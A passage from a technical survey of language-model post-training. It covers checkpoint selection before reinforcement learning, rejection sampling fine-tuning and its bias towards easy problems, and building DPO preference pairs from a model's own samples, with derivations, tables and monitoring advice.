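$$(1-p)^g + p^g.$$

For groups of eight, the share of wasted groups is 50% at $p = 8.3\%$ and 85% at $p = 2\%$. For groups of 32, it is 50% at $p = 2.1\%$. Aphale and Liu put average accuracy into the formula, which understates the share of wasted groups when problems differ in difficulty. Wasted groups can't explain why the most fine-tuned checkpoint began to decline, because its accuracy started at 19%, well above the threshold.

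They also suggest checking the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. Low entropy tended to go with worse results, but their cutoff missed the second-worst of the five checkpoints. Artificially raising the entropy of the worst checkpoint made its result even worse.

The amount of fine-tuning that gives the best starting point varies between studies. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of agents that navigate screens, one epoch led to the highest reward of the five amounts tested. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning collapsed when started from the checkpoints at epochs 1 and 16, but not from epoch 8, even though epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results peaked at a late checkpoint, around step 3,000 of 4,000.

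### Changing the initial probability directly

The models in all these comparisons differ in many ways. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, instead deliberately changed the probability of one behavior. The task was to produce a particular movie quote, and an output earned a reward only if it contained the exact quote. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quote more likely and another to suppress it. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quote.

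| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Raised: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

All four suppressed copies stayed at zero. The largest model failed without help while a slightly smaller one succeeded, so size didn't make up for a missing behavior.

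Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a single AIME problem. Reinforcement learning took the unmodified model from 3.9% to 10.2%, and the copy with a raised initial probability from 26.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2-7B had learned the quote from a starting point of 3.5%, so there is no universal threshold. With partial credit for correct steps, the unmodified model reached 92.2% on the AIME problem, so the type of reward matters too. The tests are narrow, and fine-tuning on a target can change more than its probability, but they are the most direct evidence here that the initial probability affects what reinforcement learning can achieve.

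### Comparing two checkpoints

1. Choose a few hundred problems that resemble the planned training prompts and that neither checkpoint has trained on. Use the prompt format, temperature, length limit and verifier planned for training.
2. Draw 256 samples per problem from each checkpoint and estimate pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 64. Read some of the accepted samples from problems with few successes.
3. Calculate the difference in pass@k problem by problem, with an error bar that reflects the number of problems. For best-of-N, compare the checkpoints at $k = N$. For reinforcement learning, start with pass@64.
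4. If pass@64 is too close to call, estimate the share of groups that would contain both correct and incorrect samples. For groups of $g$, this is pass@g minus pass^g, averaged over the problems. Prefer the checkpoint with the larger share.
5. If the choice is still unclear, run a trial of reinforcement learning from both. The trial shouldn't be too short, because, as Kang and colleagues note, the model that improves fastest at first may not finish ahead.

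## Fine-tuning a model on its own correct samples

The simplest way to train a model on its own outputs is to keep the samples that a verifier accepts and fine-tune on them. The main weakness of this method is poor coverage of hard problems, which yield few or no correct samples. Most of the training data therefore comes from problems the model can already solve.

### The loop

1. Draw a fixed number of samples, often between 4 and 100, for each training problem.
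2. Discard the samples that the verifier rejects.
3. Remove near-duplicates, such as solutions that use the same equations in the same order.
4. Keep at most a set number of samples per problem, so that easy problems don't fill the training set.
5. Fine-tune on the rest, usually starting from the original model and not from the latest version.
6. Sample from the new model and repeat until accuracy on held-out problems stops rising.

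### Where the loop came from

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reason before answering without a large set of worked solutions. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and had it answer each question once. Then they fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1%, and only a quarter of the training questions ever contributed an example.

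Yuan, Yuan and colleagues named rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models on human-written GSM8K solutions, drew 100 samples per training question, and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original LLaMA models on the human and generated solutions together.

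| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with own samples added | Correct samples per question | Distinct correct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct samples but did not improve when fine-tuned on them, apparently because it solved each question in few distinct ways. Keeping duplicate samples gave about the same accuracy as removing them, but training took much longer. When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, the 7B model reached 49.3% accuracy.

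In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the loop, which they called ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They drew 32 samples for each MATH problem and 64 for each problem in APPS, a programming dataset, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. Accuracy on MATH rose by about 6 points. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones when both training sets had one solution for each of the same roughly 5,000 questions. The researchers suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

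Each round of fine-tuning started from the base model. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS but much worse results on HumanEval, which was not used in training.

### How recent recipes use it

In 2025 and 2026, the loop is often one stage of a longer process. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generates four samples per question. A fresh copy of the pre-trained model is trained on the accepted samples and then goes through the second stage. *MintAct* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each kind of task, such as using a phone or a web browser. It then fine-tunes a single model on the specialists' runs that another model judged successful.

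Rejection sampling fine-tuning seems to help weaker models more. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a recipe with and without this stage before DPO. Skipping it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 42.8% to 37.1%, but lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's only from 79.6% to 78.8%.

Performance also depends on filtering the samples. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of the model's own agent runs. The average benchmark score was 0.421 after training on filtered runs and 0.205 after training on the same number of unfiltered ones.

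Discarding every failed sample also wastes information. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of failed coding runs, then kept the whole run in context but trained only on the steps it judged good. This raised the share of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for discarding failed runs. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined wrong attempts to a correct solution with short prompts to reflect. With 100,000 training examples, this beat ordinary rejection sampling by an average of two to three points across six math benchmarks. Both are distillation experiments, so the gains may differ when a model learns from its own samples.

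### The same gradient as reinforcement learning

Training on accepted samples is closely related to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct sample and 0 for an incorrect one. Let $r(y)$ be this reward and $\pi$ the model. The success probability $p(x)$ is then the expected reward, and because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla p(x) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

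Averaging $\nabla \log \pi$ over the model's samples, with each incorrect sample counted as zero, estimates the right-hand side. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct samples follows the same direction, because it also raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each of them. Zelikman and colleagues derive this result and describe their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning. The two match exactly only for the first update, because reinforcement learning then draws new samples from the updated model, while fine-tuning takes many more steps on the old ones.

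Limiting the number of samples per problem changes what the training optimizes. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over correct samples alone is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ correct}\right] = \frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)} = \nabla \log p(x).$$

If every problem contributes the same number of correct samples, the first update raises the average of $\log p$ instead of average accuracy, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct. A problem with $p = 0.01$ then gets 100 times the weight it would have if the model trained on every correct sample, provided the problem has at least one.

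### The bias towards easy problems

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of problems with $p = 0.9$, $0.1$ and $0.001$, and the model generates 64 samples for each problem.

| Success probability | Average correct samples | Chance of at least one | Share of training data | Share with a cap of 10 per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57.6 | nearly 100% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 99.9% | 10% | 39% |
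| 0.001 | 0.064 | 6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The cap improves the balance between the first two groups, but it can't supply correct samples for the third.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same bias in MetaMathQA, a popular training set whose solutions came from GPT-3.5. The part they examined had no generated solution for 51.1% of the MATH training questions at the highest of five difficulty levels. Only 10.5% of its generated solutions were for questions at this level, although it is the largest level in MATH.

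Newer datasets show a similar pattern. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, drew four samples for each of about 130,000 questions for an Indian entrance exam. All four were correct on 67,247 questions, and all four were wrong on 31,470 (24%). The model may still be able to answer some of the latter, since a question with $p = 0.3$ would produce four wrong samples 24% of the time. They used for fine-tuning only a tenth of the questions with four correct samples, and saved those with none for reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues drew 16 samples per problem on DeepMath, a harder set, and found that the model they sampled from was almost always right on about 40% of the problems and almost always wrong on about 18%.

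The bias can grow when the loop repeats. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) calls this tail narrowing, in which rare solutions, including most solutions to hard problems, gradually disappear from the training data. In the paper's experiments, the generated data contained fewer hard problems and shorter solutions than the original data, and its text was more predictable to a language model. Adding a human-written solution for each problem without a correct sample improved accuracy at every sampling budget tested, which suggests that the missing problems were one reason accuracy had been lower.

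### Equal quotas and growing budgets

One remedy is to keep sampling until every problem has the same number of correct samples. Tong and colleagues set this quota at 40. They built a second dataset in which the quota rose with difficulty, up to 192 for the hardest problems. For comparison, they built a third by drawing the same number of samples for every problem, regardless of how many were correct. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples. The table gives the accuracy of Llama3-8B after training on each one.

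| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 39.7% | 81.7% | 35.2% |
| Equal quotas | 45.3% | 82.5% | 38.7% |
| Larger quotas for harder questions | 46.6% | 81.1% | 39.7% |

The average gain was only about one point for Llama3-70B and for DeepSeekMath-7B, a model with extensive mathematical pre-training. All the samples came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, so these experiments also involve distillation. Adding only one correct sample per hard question to the comparison dataset hardly changed the results on MATH.

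Equal quotas require many more draws for hard problems. Collecting $m$ correct samples takes $m/p$ draws on average, so a quota of 40 takes 44 draws at $p = 0.9$, 400 at $p = 0.1$ and 40,000 at $p = 0.001$. The average over problems is $mC$, where $C$ is the response coverage from the first section, so a few very hard problems can account for nearly all the draws. Tong and colleagues therefore limited the number of draws per question. For the dataset with larger quotas for harder questions, filling 90% of the quotas took more than 15 million samples. They eventually filled more than 95%, with about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on an A100 GPU. They suggest that filling a smaller share might have worked nearly as well.

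A cheaper option is to spend more only on problems that are still unsolved. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, draw 2 samples for each problem, then 10 for each problem with no correct sample, then 100 for each that still has none. For the three kinds of problem above, this would give:

| Success probability | Average samples drawn | Average correct samples | Chance of at least one |
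|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3.8 | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 111 | 0.11 | 11% |

The average is about 50 draws per problem instead of 64, and problems with $p = 0.1$ now supply more training data than those with $p = 0.9$. The hardest problems still usually yield no correct samples. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a recipe for models that guide robots, leaves such problems out of fine-tuning. A later section covers other ways to handle them.

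Extra sampling on hard problems also collects more false positives. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong samples, about 36 of the 40 samples in a full quota would be wrong at $p = 0.001$. The quota would also fill after about 3,600 draws instead of 40,000, which could make the problem look much easier than it is. Zelikman and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised the sampling temperature to solve more questions. GPT-J reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and training on those samples made the model worse. Equal quotas and growing budgets therefore need a more accurate verifier than ordinary sampling does.

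### Hints that disappear before training

Another way to get samples for hard problems is to give the model the answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. When the model answers a question incorrectly, they mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model then answers correctly, they add the reasoning to the training set but remove the hint from the prompt, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

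Hints helped when they let the model train on many more questions. On CommonsenseQA, they raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the training questions, and accuracy was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without. Hints had the largest effect on addition problems. Without them, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add shorter ones, but with them it learned several lengths at once.

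The drawback of rationalization is that the model could copy the answer from the prompt, so a correct final answer is little evidence that the reasoning is correct. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in preliminary experiments and found a large increase in solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of hint against extra sampling. They ran the loop with eight samples per problem, then resampled the problems the model got right less than half the time. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks.

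| Method for hard problems | Samples drawn | Training problems covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 more samples | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 more samples | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer as a hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full solution as a hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
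| First steps of a solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone reached 37.3%, slightly better than the loop without resampling. All the hints beat extra sampling with a fraction of the compute. Hints that gave only the first steps covered the fewest problems but gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models tested, probably because the model still had to finish the solution itself. Models that saw a full solution tended to skip steps.

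### What repeated rounds add

A second round can solve problems that the first one missed, because training on easier problems may improve the model on harder ones. If the probability $p$ that a sample is correct rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of at least one correct sample in 64 rises from 6% to 47%. On MATH, Singh and colleagues reached 41.0% with two rounds and 41.9% with three, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples.

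The gains soon stop, though. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, accuracy kept rising on the training problems in the second round but fell on the test problems, which suggests overfitting. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models did worse after the loop than after fine-tuning on human solutions.

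Correct samples also become less varied in later rounds. Suppose 99% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use one method and 1% use another. A training set with ten correct samples for that problem will miss the rarer method about 90% of the time, and fine-tuning on it will usually make that method even rarer. Removing duplicates helps only if the rarer method appears in the set at least once.

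Training may favor common solutions even without such bad luck. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves, in a simplified model of reasoning, that training on correct samples keeps lowering the probability of hard reasoning paths relative to easy ones. It proposes discarding correct samples that the model already produces with high probability. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model trained only on correct samples lost entropy much faster than one trained with GRPO, which also learns from incorrect samples. Its accuracy improved more slowly once its entropy was low.

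A few rounds of this fine-tuning don't have to reduce coverage. PaLM 2-L fine-tuned with ReST-EM had a higher pass@k than the base model at every $k$ that Singh and colleagues measured, although the gap was typically largest at $k = 1$. They capped the number of samples and started again from the base model in each round, which may have helped to preserve variety.

### Rise and collapse

Continuing to update the same model can give much worse results. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that follows the gradient derived above and draws new samples at every step. Unlike the supervised loop, it never goes back to the base model. Programs that passed the tests received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost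 to zero by step 200.

That curve comes from a single run, but shorter runs also declined from their peaks. Lin trained five copies of the model for ten stages of up to 20 steps, each stage starting where the last had ended. Within a stage, pass@1 peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. By the end of the tenth stage it averaged 11.8%, less than half the original model's 25%. The size of the decline is uncertain because the measurements varied widely. After five stages, models trained this way scored 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another on problems of similar difficulty.

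A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. In a separate test with three stages of 50 steps, pass@1 ended at 22% without a penalty and 8% with one. This doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general, because the penalty in each stage applied to drift from the damaged model produced by the previous stage.

Lin got better results by stopping early. Each stage was shortened to end soon after the step at which the previous stage had peaked, and each new stage started from the best checkpoint. The final average rose to 22.2% over three runs. GRPO without early stopping reached 20.7% over five runs, but combining GRPO with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of three runs fell to zero in its last stage. Such collapses make it important to save checkpoints. Another 20 steps of training from the checkpoint at the peak of the long run ended at 81%, while 20 steps from a collapsed checkpoint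 ended at zero.

### Signs to monitor

- Track pass@1 on held-out problems at every checkpoint, and keep the best one. A growing gap between training and held-out accuracy is a sign of overfitting.
- Measure pass@k at a large $k$ as well. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, the model is losing solutions that it used to find.
- Count the training problems with no correct sample, and record how much of the training data comes from the hardest problems. If hard problems supply less of it each round, the tail is narrowing.
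- Count distinct correct solutions per problem, not just correct samples.
- Watch the entropy of the next-token distribution. A rapid fall often comes before a slowdown in learning.
- Read accepted samples from problems with few successes, and look for skipped steps and for bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer.
- Test tasks outside the training set, and check whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that repeated rounds of this kind often make a model's confidence less reliable even as its accuracy improves.

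## Building preference pairs from a model's own samples

Rejection sampling fine-tuning discards every incorrect sample. Preference training uses some of them by pairing a better response with a worse one to the same prompt. But a pair usually needs both a correct and an incorrect sample, and the model seldom produces a correct one for hard prompts.

### From samples to pairs

1. Draw $n$ responses to each prompt from the model.
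2. Score each response with a verifier if the task has right answers, or with a reward model if it doesn't. (A later section covers models that score their own responses.)
3. Pick a chosen and a rejected response. With a verifier, take one correct and one incorrect sample. With a reward model, take the highest-scoring response and a lower-scoring one.
4. Drop the prompts that have no usable pair.
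5. Freeze a copy of the model as a reference, then train the model on the pairs with DPO, often for a single epoch.
6. For iterative or online DPO, sample from the updated model, add the new pairs and train again.

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) sampled five solutions to each math problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sampled 64 responses to each of 20,000 general prompts and scored them with a reward model. They paired the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average. Earlier work had found that this was better than rejecting the lowest-scoring response.

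### How often a prompt yields a pair

A prompt yields no pair in the same cases in which a GRPO group is wasted: when all $n$ samples are correct or all are incorrect. With success probability $p$, the chance of a pair is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n-p^n.$$

| Success probability | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 47% |
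| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 6% |

Very easy prompts yield as few pairs as very hard ones, but it is simpler to get more pairs from the easy ones. Xu and colleagues also have the model damage its own correct solutions by changing about ten tokens in a step, for example by swapping a number or dropping a term. A prompt then needs only one correct sample to yield a pair. At $p = 0.99$, this would raise the yield from 8% to nearly 100%. At $p = 0.01$, the yield would barely change, because the missing response is the correct one. Training on both kinds of pair improved Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH.

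Verifier errors matter most for the hardest prompts, where false positives can outnumber correct samples. When they do, most pairs meant to rank a correct response above an incorrect one contain two wrong responses. Reward model scores can't reveal this problem, because some response always gets the highest score, even if all 64 are wrong.

### The DPO loss

The loss for a set of pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

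Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the frozen reference is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

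As Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, recount, the loss comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the aim is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

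where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the subtraction, so no separate reward model is needed. DPO puts $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the observed preferences as likely as possible.

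Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so each pair has a predicted preference of 50%. To raise the prediction to 90% at $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which over 200 tokens is a relative change of only about 12% per token. Each pair's weight in the gradient is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, so a pair contributes less once the model has learned it.

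### Why unlikely responses stay unlikely

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is 1 higher than all the others becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to them. If it starts with a probability of one in a million, it ends at only about 2%, even with perfect training.

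| Starting probability | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00015% | 0.022% | 83% |

The table also applies to $p$ as a whole if every correct response has a reward of 1 and every incorrect one a reward of 0.

Actual training can fall far short of this optimum, because the loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the only pair has A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60% has the same loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%, since the ratio of A to B is the same. If C is the best response, the model can't learn that from this data.

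Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result and show where it fails in a real network. After one step on a single pair, the probabilities of most other responses hardly changed, but one response similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely. So DPO can raise the probability of a good response that appears in no pair, if that response resembles a chosen one.

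The same spillover can do harm. When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs at once, the probability of many chosen responses fell, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the probability of the rejected responses falls further. The probability then shifts to other responses, which may be worse. Xu and colleagues guard against this by adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct response whenever its probability drops below its probability under the reference model.

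### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Preference pairs are on-policy if both responses come from the model being trained. These pairs target mistakes the model makes, but the chosen response can't be better than the model's best sample. Off-policy pairs from other models can include better responses, though these may be ones that the model being trained would almost never write.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared on-policy and off-policy data in every order over two rounds of training. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the same preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following.

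| Round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it started with off-policy pairs and then switched to on-policy ones. Phi-2 barely changed with any data, so its results are little help in comparing the two. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses first and good ones later. A similar explanation, based on coverage, is that Zephyr's early samples may have included too few good responses to choose from, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

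Zhang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for on-policy pairs. They trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses in seven languages, both separately for each language and jointly. Average scores rose in 10 of the 14 cases, by up to 3.6 points. When they used responses from aya-3B instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many scores were flat or slightly lower. They attribute the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to the quality of the responses. But aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so this comparison can't rule out quality as the cause.

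Drawing new samples from the updated model during training didn't always help. In a small test on Danish tasks, DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own responses gained about 0.6 points, while an online version stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online version learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The online version also drew only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

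Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than its source. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model. When they always used the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. Making 10% of the data on-policy, by using the model's own responses as the rejected ones, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

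In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 3-billion-parameter model the rejected one, without checking the answers. On mathematics, DPO on these pairs did about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model's responses alone made Nemotron worse, so the gain can't have come from imitating those responses and must have come from the difference between the two responses in each pair.

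Lee and colleagues then used stronger models to write the chosen responses. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but those in science and coding improved steadily. They attribute the gains to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. But the rejected responses always came from the same 3B model, so improving the chosen responses also widened the gap, and either could have produced the gains. When Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points to the win rate.

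### When every response is wrong

If all the samples for a prompt are wrong, one can drop the prompt or pair a less wrong response with a more wrong one. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested the second option on four tasks in which wrong answers can be partly right. In one task, the model had to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

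They sampled ten answers per problem, removed the correct ones and asked language models to rank the rest. In the best method, GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 5, and only the 10% of pairs with the largest grade differences were kept. This method ordered 70.9% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was much less accurate on its own wrong answers than on those of weaker models.

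Next, they trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 such pairs. The table shows its accuracy on three of the tasks when it had generated all the answers in the pairs itself.

| Task | Before training | Wrong-over-wrong pairs | Correct-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing facts | 55.5% | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |

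Training on pairs of wrong answers alone doubled accuracy on shortest-path problems and worked better there than the usual kind of pair. On questions about missing facts, correct answers helped far more. The test sets had about 60 questions or fewer, so the smaller differences may be noise. On two related tasks that weren't in the training data, answers became less wrong, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average.

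This experiment doesn't show that wrong-over-wrong pairs can help a model solve problems it otherwise never solves. Yao and colleagues created the shortage of correct answers by deleting them, and Llama3-8B could already solve more than half of the missing-facts problems. Such pairs might still help on an unsolved problem if partial progress leads towards a full solution, as a shorter path does. If the less wrong answer comes from a dead-end approach, they would train the model to use that approach more often.

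### What the pairs teach

More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues reported in April 2026 that training on preference pairs improved a model's score even when the incorrect solution was marked as preferred over the correct one. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B and built four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They trained Nemotron-8B on each set. The untrained model scored about 71.1%. Correct-over-incorrect pairs did best, with 73.0%, and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs did worst, with 71.9%.

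Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. They support this with a separate experiment in which another model rated each solution for qualities such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in rating matched or beat training on all 16,500.

That explanation doesn't account well for the reversed pairs, because incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. At the start of training, swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the gradient, so if training on one order helps the model, training on the other should have the opposite effect. The gain that both orders share must come from something else, such as likelihood displacement, or from noise in the evaluation. On a 500-problem benchmark with one sample per problem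 and 90% accuracy, sampling alone can cause a standard error of up to 1.3 points, although averaging over several benchmarks reduces it.

We also can't infer much from this result about uncovered problems, because Nemotron-4B must have solved all 3,500 problems at least once for the correct-over-correct pairs to exist. The larger model could probably solve most of them already. In Yao and colleagues' missing-facts task, where the model had more to learn, correct answers made a difference of over 20 points.

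### How long online DPO can miss a good response

Repeated rounds can make rare responses more likely. Kim and colleagues recommend updating the reference after each round so that gains accumulate. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that rises from one in a million to 2% in the first round would reach 99.8% in the second. This assumes that the response appears in the pairs, which requires the model to sample it first.

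Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail at this step. Their version keeps the reference fixed, draws two responses from the current model in each round, labels them and retrains on all the pairs so far. They consider a single prompt with just two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of its objective for

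$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds. That is about 259 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

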